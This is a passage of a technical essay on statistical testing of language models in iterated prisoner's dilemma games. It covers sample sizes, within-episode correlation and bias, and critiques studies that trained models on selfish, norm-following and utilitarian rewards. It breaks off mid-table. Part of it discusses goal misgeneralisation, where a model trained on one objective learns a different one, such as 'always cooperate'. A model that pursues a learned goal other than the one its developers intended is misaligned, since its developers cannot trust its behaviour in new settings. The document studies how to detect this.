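(A similar formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives 17, 59 and 197, because it does not average the two rates when it sets the threshold for a false alarm.)

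The number of rounds needed depends heavily on how often the opponent produces the state. The model that cooperated 98% of the time reached mutual defection with Tit-for-Tat in 0.04% of rounds, so 62 choices there would take 155,000 rounds. If the other state is very common, the tester knows its rate almost exactly and needs only 24 to 34 choices in the rare state to tell 0.9 from 0.7, depending on which rate belongs to the rare state.

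### How long a run separates simple rules

In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) calculated how many rounds an observer must see to identify a strategy. They considered the 16 deterministic rules that depend only on the last round, in a population where everyone uses the same rule and makes the wrong move with a small probability ε. Always Cooperate and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift both produce mutual cooperation in nearly every round. They differ only in how they respond after one player cooperates and the other defects (CD or DC), and each of these outcomes occurs in only about a fraction ε of rounds. The observer therefore needs far more than 1/ε observations. With 1% errors, it takes about 150 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing even one CD or DC.

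Kim and colleagues classify Tit-for-Tat as easy to identify because two Tit-for-Tat players who make occasional errors spend a quarter of their time in each state. But they do so only in long games. With a 1% error rate, about four in five ten-round games between Tit-for-Tat players contain no errors and look like games between unconditional cooperators.

Han and colleagues had too few observations of some states. Each of their 250 combinations of model, language and payoff scale supplied 720 choices after the opening round, but they dropped 38 combinations because at least one state had occurred fewer than 30 times. Even 30 observations give an imprecise estimate. If a model cooperates in 15 of 30 choices, the 95% confidence interval for its cooperation rate runs from 33% to 67%.

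Longer episodes provide more choices, but the later ones may not come from the same policy as the earlier ones. For *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (2022), Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues had 92 people play 100 rounds with a fixed partner, using the same payoffs as the game of giving. They concluded that games shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game. A trained language model's weights do not change during a test, but its play can still change as the record in its prompt grows, as DeepSeek's did against Tit-for-Tat. Montero-Porras and colleagues repeated their analysis on four blocks of 25 rounds, and a tester can do the same to check for changes in play before combining early and late rounds.

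### Choices from the same episode

The sample sizes above assume independent choices. Choices within an episode usually are not independent, because a model that misjudges its opponent early on may treat it the same way in every later round. Let ρ be the correlation between two choices that a model makes in the same state of the same episode. If the model cooperates there at rate $p$, and two such choices are both cooperative with probability $p_{\text{both}}$, then

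$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{both}} - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

For example, with $p$ = 0.7 and $p_{\text{both}}$ = 0.553, ρ is 0.3. If each episode visits the state $m$ times, the tester needs more choices by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With five visits per episode and a correlation of 0.3, it is 2.2, so the tester needs about 137 choices instead of 62, which takes 28 episodes instead of 13.

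The correlation can be much higher. For the model described earlier that tossed a coin before each episode to choose between Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate, the correlation between responses to defection is 0.81. Three of its responses in one episode give only as much information as 1.15 independent ones. Each extra round also adds less information than the last. However long an episode lasts, it is worth at most 1/ρ independent choices, which is 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3.

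Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on benchmarks whose problems come in related groups. One was GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school maths problem by changing details in a template. The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74. A score from 100 problems, each from a different template, had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and a 95% interval that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. In SWE-bench Verified, which has programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Because the correlation varies so much between benchmarks, a tester should not borrow one from another test, and the 0.3 above is only an illustration.

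A tester can estimate the correlation from a small pilot. Qiu estimated it from 15 of the original maths questions and widened the intervals for the other questions by the square root of the design effect, which raised their coverage to between 93% and 98%. The same approach works for a conditional cooperation rate if the tester divides the number of choices by the design effect before calculating the Wilson interval. If a model cooperates in 45 of 50 choices from ten episodes and the correlation is 0.3, the 50 choices count as about 23 independent choices, and the interval widens from 79–96% to 71–97%.

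Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole episodes at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. Han and colleagues used it and kept both players' moves together, because the two copies of a model react to each other. The method needs many episodes. In Qiu's tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the standard formula for grouped data, which Miller recommends, gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

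### Repeated prompts and repeated training runs

The same problem arises if the tester reuses written histories. Ten histories with 40 answers each provide 400 choices, but if answers to the same history have a correlation of 0.3, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 32 independent choices.

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer, apart from small numerical differences between runs. A hundred repetitions therefore count as one observation. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour under test. A model that cooperates with probability 0.7 in some state would appear to cooperate every time at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

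At ordinary sampling temperatures, repetition helps a little. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, asking it four times halves it, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance with only twice as many answers. Likewise, for a fixed number of answers, it is better to sample new game histories than to collect repeated answers to old ones.

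A claim about a training method needs evidence from several training runs. A developer who trains one model with the norm-following reward and tests that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) thousands of times learns a lot about the checkpoint. But another run with a different random seed might have produced a different policy, so the checkpoint is only one observation of the method.

Suppose runs of the same method produce models whose cooperation rates after defection average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. The table shows how far an estimate of that average would typically be from 80%.

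| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 choices from one run | 10.2 points |
| 4,000 choices from one run | 10.0 points |
| 80 choices from each of five runs | 4.9 points |

Collecting ten times as many choices from one checkpoint barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 400 across five runs halves it. With a single run, the tester also can't estimate how much results vary between runs. Five runs allow only a rough estimate, so the 95% interval should extend 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, making it about 27 points wide.

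If a tester compares two methods only by how their runs rank, each method needs at least four runs to reach the usual 5% significance level. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in 2 of those every run in one group beats every run in the other. With three runs each, chance alone would therefore produce even the clearest possible result 10% of the time. With four runs each, the figure is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

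### A bias in short episodes

Averaging the rates from separate episodes can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed this with sequences of four fair coin flips. For each sequence, they calculated the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head. The average of these shares over many sequences is about 0.405, although the coin lands heads half the time after a head.

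Four coin flips can produce 16 equally likely sequences. Two have no head in the first three flips, so they have no share to calculate. The other 14 divide as follows.

| Flips that follow a head | Sequences | Total such flips | Heads among them | Average share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| All | 14 | 24 | 12 | 40.5% |

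Each head, unless it comes last, adds another flip to count, so sequences with many heads after heads also have more flips that follow a head. Averaging the shares gives every sequence the same weight, which is too much for sequences with few such flips. Adding up the counts before dividing gives 12 out of 24, the correct 50%.

When a tester splits a model's choices by its previous move, the model's own cooperation plays the same role as a head in a series of coin tosses. If a model chooses by coin toss in every round of a ten-round episode, its per-episode cooperation rates average 44.5% after its own cooperation and 55.5% after its own defection. A tester could easily mistake this 11-point gap for a tendency to switch moves. In a 100-round episode, the gap is about 1 point.

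The bias also arises when the tester splits by the opponent's last move and the opponent responds to the model. Against Tit-for-Tat, the model's choices again determine how many rounds count. If the opponent moves at random or follows a script, the model's choices don't affect how often it faces each move, so splitting by that move alone causes no bias. The tester can also avoid the bias by giving the model a written history and asking for a single choice.

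In real games, the remedy is to total the cooperative choices and the visits to a state across all episodes, then divide the first total by the second. With many episodes, this gives the correct rate for a model that follows one policy throughout. With only a few, some bias remains, but it is smaller. If the model's policy changes between episodes, the combined rate gives more weight to the episodes that visit the state most often, so it may not describe a typical episode. The interval still has to account for the correlation within episodes.

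### Getting more from each choice

If a model answers without reasoning first, the tester may be able to read the probability of each action from its output, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and some providers report these. One reading replaces many sampled answers to the same prompt. If the probability of cooperation is 0.7, an estimate from 62 sampled answers would still have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are evenly spread, reading them reduces the variance by two thirds, the most that repeated sampling could achieve. The tester still needs many different histories. If the model reasons before it answers, the final probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the tester has to sample the reasoning repeatedly.

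Pairing makes comparisons more precise. Two models can respond to the same set of histories, or one model can respond to two versions of each history that differ only in the opponent's last move. Analysing the difference within each pair removes variation that affects both answers. If the two cooperation probabilities are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller gives a reduction of a third for this case, but his formula gives a half.) With one sampled move per history instead of a probability, pairing reduces the variance by only a sixth, because the two moves are sampled independently.

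Sequential testing lets the tester stop early when the answer is clear. The tester must set the stopping rule in advance, because checking an ordinary 5% test after every fifth of the data, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false alarm rate to about 14%. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is one such rule. To decide whether a model's cooperation rate in some state is 0.9 or 0.7, the tester starts with odds of 1 and multiplies them by 0.9/0.7 after each cooperative choice and by 0.1/0.3 after each defection. The tester accepts 0.9 when the odds reach 16 and 0.7 when they fall below 0.21. These limits correspond to a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. The test would end if the first two choices were defections or the first twelve were cooperative. On average it takes between 10 and 20 choices, compared with 26 for a fixed-size test of the same two rates.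 The choices must be independent, so each should come from a different episode or history.

When many states have only a few choices each, the tester can estimate their cooperation rates together. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes hierarchical models as a compromise between analysing each group separately and combining all the data. This partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average of the groups, and moves it further when the group has little data. Suppose a model cooperates after DC at an average rate of 80% across a payoff sweep, and the analysis gives this average the weight of ten choices. If one game has only four choices after DC, two of them cooperative, its estimate becomes (8 + 2)/(10 + 4), or 71%, instead of 50%.

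States should share information only if each competing objective predicts similar behaviour across them, as with CC with six rounds left and CC with five. Pooling the rates after CC and CD would shrink the difference that separates a norm-follower from a utilitarian. Pooling across a payoff sweep can also blur the point at which a model switches, so it suits rates that show no sign of changing with the payoffs.

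### Testing many states and games

A tester who compares two models in four states of each of ten games runs 40 tests. Even if the models were identical, an average of two tests would be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 40 tests then needs a p-value of 0.125% or less, and telling 0.9 from 0.7 takes 131 choices per state instead of 62. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 40, the next with 5% divided by 39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For an exploratory search across many games, the tester may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which controls the expected share of false alarms among the significant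 results.

The easiest way to correct for multiple comparisons is to run fewer tests. The objectives imply different actions in only a few states, so a tester can specify the comparisons for those states before collecting data and treat all others as exploratory.

### What 400 choices can buy

Suppose a tester can collect 400 choices from one model. They could come from 40 real games of ten rounds, 400 different written histories, or 40 written histories with ten answers each. In the real games, the opponent copies the model's last move but does the opposite 20% of the time, and the model cooperates in about 98% of rounds. The table shows roughly how many independent choices each design is equivalent to in each state, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between choices from the same game or history.

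| Design | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real games | 100 | 59 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| 400 histories, one answer each | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 histories, ten answers each | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The real games yield 360 choices after the opening round. About 278 of them follow CC, but because they are correlated, they provide only as much information as about 100 independent choices. The games provide enough data to distinguish a cooperation rate of 0.9 after CC from one of 0.7 after CD, but almost no information about responses to DC and DD.

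Testing 400 different histories gives 100 choices in each of the four states, which is just enough to tell a rate of 0.9 from 0.75. It is also enough to tell 0.9 from 0.7 in all six comparisons between states, which takes 96 choices per state with a Bonferroni correction. Telling 0.9 from 0.8 would take twice as many histories. With only 40 histories, the tester could tell 0.9 from 0.5 but not from 0.7. If the model never defects in the 200 choices after CC and DC, its rate of norm violations there is probably below 1.5%.

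The tester could check the written histories against real play by using 80 histories per state and the remaining 80 choices for eight real games. Those games would provide about 70 choices after CC and CD, but because choices within a game are correlated, they would be equivalent to only 20 to 30 independent choices. That is enough to detect only a large difference between real and written play.

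A payoff sweep leaves fewer choices for each estimate. Testing six values of the benefit $b$, and counting choices after the opponent cooperates separately from those after it defects, gives 12 cells of 33 choices each. This is enough to tell a rate of 0.9 in one cell from 0.5 in another, but not 0.9 from 0.7. Running the sweep at three payoff scales, with the same number of choices per cell, would take about 1,200 choices.

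To compare two training methods, the tester could train five models with each method and give all ten the original 400-choice test, which makes 4,000 choices. In Han and colleagues' study, 40,000 choices cost from $3.68 with GPT-5.4 Nano to $67 with Grok 4.20, so 4,000 at the same rates would cost from 37 cents to $6.70. Those models wrote only about two tokens (words or parts of words) per choice, and models that reason before choosing would cost considerably more. Training the ten models would probably still cost more than testing them.

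## What tests of models trained on different objectives found

In a 2025 study, Tennant and colleagues trained the same language model on the game of giving with selfish, norm-following and utilitarian rewards in turn. The study is therefore a good test of how much scores and action rates can show about which objective a model learned. In earlier papers, from 2023 and 2024, they had tried moral rewards on simple learners trained from scratch.

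Tennant and colleagues wanted to state a model's moral goal openly by writing it into the reward. Developers usually align language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) points out that an algorithm can learn from such data without anyone specifying a moral framework. Tennant and colleagues hoped that a written reward would help against goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves well in training but has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. One of their own models appears to have done this.

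### How the models learned

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They chose a small model because many deployed agents will have to run on individual devices with little compute. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

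The model trained mainly against Tit-for-Tat. Other runs used a second language model that was learning at the same time, or one of three fixed strategies: Random, Always Defect and Always Cooperate. The four main rewards were the model's own payoff, the norm penalty, the sum of both payoffs, and own payoff combined with the norm penalty. In two more versions, the model trained on its own payoff for the first half of the episodes, then on either the norm penalty or the sum of both payoffs. Every reward included a penalty for answers that named neither action.

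The own-payoff reward can favour a strategic or a myopic player, depending on how the algorithm assigned credit. It favours a strategic player if a move gets credit for the points it brings in later rounds, and a myopic one if each move gets credit only for its own round.

The study describes one update per batch of rounds and does not mention summing rewards across rounds. It used TRL, an open-source training library. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the PPO trainer generates a response to each prompt in a batch, estimates values for the words within each response, and uses the reward for each response to update the model. The library verl, which adapted its code for this step from TRL, works the same way, so its discount factor applies between the words of one answer, not between rounds of a game. Unless Tennant and colleagues added a step that the paper leaves out, the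 training was myopic, meaning it did not credit a move for its effect on rewards in later rounds.

The best response to each reward is easy to work out under myopic training. The numbers in the table are the extra reward the better move earns in the current round.

| Training reward | After the opponent's cooperation | After the opponent's defection | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 | Always Defect |
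| Norm | Cooperate, by 3 | No difference | Any policy that cooperates after cooperation |
| Sum of payoffs | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 | Always Cooperate |
| Own payoff and norm | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 | Tit-for-Tat |

The combined reward favours Tit-for-Tat although no part of it rewards retaliation. The penalty for defecting on a cooperator outweighs the 1 point gained, but where there is no penalty, that extra point makes defecting the higher-scoring move.

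The training opponent does not affect this table, because a move in the game of giving has the same immediate effect whatever the other player does. The opponent only changes how often each state comes up. Tennant and colleagues chose Tit-for-Tat partly as a good "teacher" of retaliation and reciprocity, but it retaliates one round after a defection. When each round's reward is credited only to that round's move, the points lost to retaliation count against the model's next move, so the model cannot learn from them that defecting was a mistake.

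The opponent matters more for norm training, because the norm reward depends on the model's move only after the opponent has cooperated. Always Defect never cooperates, so the reward can differ between the model's two moves only in the first round of an episode, and only if the randomly chosen previous round in the first prompt shows the opponent cooperating. In five-round episodes, that would be about one round in ten.

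### The utilitarian-trained model

The model trained on its own payoff learned to defect, as the table predicts. This is also evidence that the training was myopic, since a patient strategic player would have learned to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games: Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and a coordination game in which mutual defection gives the largest total payoff. The actions had new labels, and the opponent moved at random.

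The utilitarian-trained model cooperated almost always, regardless of the payoffs or whether the opponent had just cooperated or defected. Because it cooperated after cooperation, it followed the norm just as well as the norm-trained model did, without being trained to. In the coordination game, however, its cooperation lowered the total payoff it was trained to maximise.

To see how large such a loss can be, suppose two defectors get 4 points each, two cooperators get 1 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. Against an opponent who chooses by coin toss, defecting produces an expected combined total of 4 points per round and cooperating produces 1, so a utilitarian who reads the table should defect every time.

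"Utilitarian" is therefore an accurate name for this model's reward but a poor description of what it learned. "Always cooperate" fits its behaviour in all five games, while "maximise the total" fails in the one game where the two rules clearly disagree. This isn't surprising, because the model was trained on a single payoff table in which cooperating added 2 to the total in every state. Calculating totals would have earned the same reward as ignoring the numbers and cooperating, and the second rule is probably much easier for a small model to learn.

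The model may have learned the objective of maximising the total payoff but been unable to read an unfamiliar table. Asking it separate questions about the payoffs would help to check this. Even if that were the explanation, a developer could not rely on the model to maximise welfare in a new game.

The same problem affects Tennant and colleagues' report that norm-following generalised better than the utilitarian policies across the four other games. A model that always cooperates satisfies the norm in every game, because the norm does not refer to payoffs, but it fails in the coordination game when judged by total payoff. Two models with this same policy would therefore get different generalisation results if one had been trained on the norm and the other on total payoff. The norm-trained model in the study may have learned its objective more thoroughly, but the comparison could favour it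 even if it had not.

The norm-trained model's behaviour after a defection is weak evidence about its objective. The reward there is zero for both moves, so the behaviour comes from the model's earlier training and from whatever carries over from the states where the norm applies. If the model learned to cooperate after cooperation by becoming more cooperative in general, it would play close to Always Cooperate and be hard to distinguish from the utilitarian-trained model.

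Tennant and colleagues describe training a model on its own payoff and then on the utilitarian or norm reward as "unlearning" a selfish strategy, by which they mean changing which principles take priority, not removing knowledge. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation in every state, so it should replace defection everywhere. The norm reward does not discourage defecting on defectors, so a model trained on its own payoff and then on the norm could end up playing Tit-for-Tat. A model trained on the norm from the start would keep whatever response to defection it began with. Both models could have zero norm violations and differ only in how often they defect after an opponent defects.

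### New labels and swapped labels

Tennant and colleagues tested the models with action labels that had not appeared in training, so a model that had only learned to write "action1" could not succeed by repeating it. They also repeated their baseline training with the two labels reversed, so that "action1" meant defection. The model behaved slightly differently early in training, but the overall course of learning did not change.

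The swapped-label result shows that the outcome did not depend on an initial preference for one label, but not that a trained model bases its choices on what the labels mean. In the main training prompt, cooperation is both "action1" and the first row of the payoff table. A model could learn to choose the first row, and it would still do so with new labels if the rows kept their order. Training with the labels reversed would produce a second model with the opposite habit.

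Reversing the order of the rows in half of a finished model's test prompts would show whether it always chooses the first row. This check is particularly important for the utilitarian-trained model, because that habit would also explain why it cooperated in every game.

### How much a test of this size can show

Ten episodes of five rounds give 50 choices. Against a random opponent, about 25 of those come after the opponent cooperated, and only those can violate the norm. If a trained model committed no violations in 25 choices, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11%, with 95% confidence. Five seeds would give about 125 such choices, and if none were violations, the bound would fall to 2.4%.

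The lower figure describes the average of those five models rather than the training method. A method that produces a norm-breaking model in as many as 45% of runs could still produce five good runs in a row.

A test against a random opponent also gives little data on half of each policy, because the utilitarian-trained model rarely reaches DC or DD and the own-payoff model rarely reaches CC or CD. Comparing the two models' rates after the opponent cooperates therefore mostly compares the utilitarian-trained model's play after CC with the own-payoff model's play after DC.

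Both problems could be fixed with little computation here. The prompt shows only the last round and the model answers without reasoning first, so for one game with one set of labels, its whole policy consists of its answers to four prompts. Reading the action probabilities for those prompts would give the exact cooperation rate in every state without playing any rounds. The remaining uncertainty would come from the wording, the payoffs and the training seed, so any extra testing should vary those.

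### When the selfish-trained model earns less

Against Tit-for-Tat, the model trained on its own payoff gets one of the lowest payoffs, because it defects steadily, which earns about 1 point per round, while steady cooperation earns 3.

The table shows long-run payoffs for these two policies, which are close to what the own-payoff and utilitarian-trained models learned.

| Opponent | Own payoff, Always Defect | Own payoff, Always Cooperate | Welfare, Always Defect | Welfare, Always Cooperate |
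|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Random | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Always Cooperate | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Always Defect | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Against Tit-for-Tat, the utilitarian-trained model earned the higher payoff for itself over a whole episode, so by that measure it was the more successful selfish player. But this ranking does not show what each model learned, and it reverses when the opponent stops responding to the model's moves.

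The training curve would be just as misleading. In a long game against Tit-for-Tat, a model that cooperates in half the rounds earns 2 points per round. As myopic training teaches it to defect, its average falls towards 1. Each update makes the model better at choosing the move with the higher immediate reward, but its average reward declines because its past defections put it in worse states. A developer who saw the falling curve might think the training had failed, even though an algorithm that credits each round separately should produce this result.

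The curves for the other rewards would improve. The sum of payoffs rises from 4 to 6 as a half-cooperative model learns to cooperate fully, and the norm penalty shrinks to zero. These differences come from combining Tit-for-Tat with myopic credit, so they are not evidence that moral rewards are easier to learn than selfish ones.

### Models that learned from worked solutions

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) also trained selfish and moral versions of one model, but they used imitation instead of rewarding the model for its own play. They wrote down a utility function, solved economic games for the strategies that maximise it, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting reasoning and choices.

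The games included a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A strategy in this game consists of three probabilities of cooperating: when moving first, when moving second after cooperation, and when moving second after defection. The last two are conditional cooperation rates. They are easier to interpret than the rates from a repeated game because there is no later round, so the second player cannot be returning cooperation in order to get more of it later.

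One version of the model, *homo economicus*, cares only about its own payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, whose work Lu and colleagues draw on, write this preference as

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the player's expected payoff when it uses strategy $x$ and its partner uses $y$. The second term is the payoff the player would get if its partner also used $x$, weighted by $\kappa$.

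In the game of giving, suppose the player is equally likely to move first or second, and its partner usually cooperates when moving first and returns cooperation when moving second. The player loses 1 point by returning cooperation, but it moves second only half the time, so its expected loss is half a point. If everyone returned cooperation, a giver would lose 1 point and a receiver would gain 3, an average gain of 1 point per player. The player should therefore return cooperation if $\kappa$ exceeds $(1-\kappa)/2$, which is true when $\kappa$ is above one third.

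After a defection, however, the player defects. A player that always cooperates when it moves first would never see a copy of itself defect, so the thought experiment does not apply and the player chooses based on its own payoff. The next table compares this result with those for the other objectives, for the same kind of partner.

| Objective | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
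|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo economicus* | Cooperate, if the partner is likely enough to return it | Defect | Defect |
| *Homo moralis*, κ above ⅓ | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Norm-following | **No prediction** | Cooperate | **No prediction** |

*Homo moralis* follows the norm against defecting on a cooperator, but it isn't utilitarian. It responds like Tit-for-Tat, the policy that the combined reward favours in Tennant and colleagues' training. So even a moral agent built from an explicit formula can produce the same conditional rates as an agent trained on a selfish reward plus a penalty.

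Lu and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated more than a payoff-maximising player would and responded little to changes in incentives. In the January 2026 version of their paper, o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, came closer to maximising its payoff. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a small set of solutions moved it towards whichever preference had been used to generate them. One of their stated aims was for the model to adapt to changes in payoffs, which the utilitarian-trained Gemma model seems unable to do.

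Both versions then faced dilemmas about self-driving cars, outside the training games. Both endorsed saving the larger number of people, so their answers did not distinguish them. But when asked whether they would buy such a car, the selfish version became less willing if family members would be at risk, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were.

The second application was a repeated pricing game between two firms. The benchmark was the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price.

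| Model | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | Highest prices, near the monopoly level | Slightly above the Nash price |
| *Homo economicus* version | Moderately above the Nash price | At the Nash price |
| *Homo moralis* version | Above the Nash price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the Nash price |

Lu and colleagues read this as a sign that moral preferences may lead to more stable and more competitive behaviour. Low prices benefit customers, but a firm maximising the moral utility function should not choose them if $\pi$ is its profit. At the Nash price, each firm already earns the most it can given its rival's price, so a firm that raises its price slightly loses almost nothing. If both firms raise their prices slightly, both earn more. Any positive weight on "what if we both did this?" should therefore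 push the price above the Nash level, towards collusion.

The moral version moved in the opposite direction under the competitive prompt. It may have counted the customers' interests as well as the firms', or learned from the training examples that a moral player gives up profit. Either would be reasonable to learn, but neither is the formula that generated its training data. As with the utilitarian-trained Gemma model, the new game revealed a difference between the training objective and the one that best describes the behaviour, though in this case the difference happened to benefit the public.

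The results for the selfish version are easier to reconcile with its training. It priced at the Nash level when the prompt stressed competition and higher when the prompt encouraged collusion. In a repeated game, high prices can serve a firm's own interest if its rival also keeps prices high. The prompt affected all three models' prices, with the largest gap between the two prompts for the original GPT-4o and the smallest for the moral version. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* recommends varying prompts, roles and payoffs together, to separate a model's stable behaviour from its reactions to wording.

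### Which training games carry over

Both studies claim that what a model learns in one game can carry over to others. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant and colleagues' test games resemble the training game too closely, and that the large amount of training makes generalisation harder to prove. It also criticises both studies for focusing on the model's choices and neglecting the reasoning behind them. This criticism is less fair to Lu and colleagues, at least in the 2026 versions, because their training data include reasoning.

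How much a test game differs from the prisoner's dilemma matters, but so does whether the candidate rules recommend different moves in it. The coordination game uses the same kind of prompt and a payoff table of the same size as the prisoner's dilemma, yet it is the most informative of the five games because "cooperate" and "maximise the total" recommend different moves. A very different setting in which both rules recommend the same act would provide evidence of transfer but would not show which rule had transferred.

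*Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests transfer to much less similar settings. It fine-tuned language models with moral rewards on numerical games with no moral language, then placed them in interactive environments unrelated to the games. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, not on two-player reciprocity games. The complexity of the training game also had to suit the model's ability.

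The negative result directly concerns the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player reciprocity game. In that game, a model can follow the norm perfectly by copying its opponent's last move, but that rule has no obvious meaning when no opponent is cooperating or defecting. In a public goods game, a contribution helps several people at once, and no single partner's move determines what the model should do. Learning to contribute may therefore be closer to learning to avoid harming others in general. This explanation is speculative, and the difference could also come from the number of players, the range of possible contributions or the difficulty of the game.

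A fall in harmful actions, like a pooled cooperation rate, has several possible explanations. The model may have come to care about the people affected, learned a rule against certain acts, or become less willing to act. Counting how often it still completes harmless tasks would test the last explanation. Comparing it with a model trained for the same amount on the same games, but with a selfish reward, would show whether the moral reward caused the fall. The largest reduction was 35%, so the typical effect was presumably smaller.

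Training on a series of games can also lower payoffs. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) trained agents on progressively more complex games before a repeated public goods game with punishment, and this lowered their payoffs by 27.4%. By contrast, letting agents exchange a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3% in a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if enough others also cooperate.

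When players can punish each other, payoffs fall if players contribute less, but also if they contribute as before and punish more. The lower payoffs therefore do not necessarily mean that the agents had become more selfish. An agent that had learned to enforce a norm strictly could reduce payoffs as much as one that had learned to keep its money. Measuring contribution and punishment rates separately, and splitting each by what the other players had just done, would distinguish these two kinds of agent.

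Reward design is also becoming more complicated. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, a position paper by Tennant and colleagues, concedes that fixed moral rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users. It proposes combining them with reward models learned from people's preferences. This may well produce better behaviour, but a tester could no longer work out the best move in each state from a formula, which is possible for the four rewards in the table above. The tester would first have to measure how the learned reward model scores each move.

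## What conditional action rates cannot settle

Even when a tester knows a model's exact cooperation rate in every state, the model's objective can remain unclear. Testers can have this knowledge in practice: *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had language models write their strategies as algorithms, so that people could inspect them before deployment. An algorithm that defects after the opponent defects and otherwise cooperates specifies exactly what the player will do. But a norm-follower could have written it, and so could a utilitarian or strategic player with suitable beliefs about the opponent.

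### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a player's reward from its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proved that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. This holds for players who always choose the best move and for noisy players who choose better moves more often.

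The game of giving against Tit-for-Tat provides a small example. Each cooperative move loses the model 1 point now and brings it 3 in the next round. Now credit each gift to the round in which the model earned it, discounted by γ for the delay. If $c_t$ is 1 when the model cooperates in round $t$ and 0 when it defects, its reward becomes

$$1 + (3\gamma - 1)\,c_t$$

With γ = 0.9, this is a fixed bonus of 1.7 points for every cooperative move. A player who cares only about its own score and a player who simply likes cooperating, by 1.7 points a time, therefore make the same choices against Tit-for-Tat. Even their mistakes are equally frequent if they are equally noisy. (An announced last round breaks the equivalence, because the last gift never arrives.)

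The same calculation converts the utilitarian reward into a bonus of 3.8 points per cooperative move. In a common model of noisy choice, the odds of cooperating are $e^{\beta B}$ to 1, where $B$ is the bonus and β measures how sensitive the player is to points. With β = 1, the selfish player cooperates 85% of the time and the utilitarian player 98%. But a selfish player with β = 2.24 also cooperates 98% of the time, so a tester can use these rates to tell the two objectives apart only if they already know the player's β.

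A second kind of ambiguity appears when the opponent tosses a coin. The table shows how much two players value each outcome.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish player cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Selfish player defects | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second player cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second player defects | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

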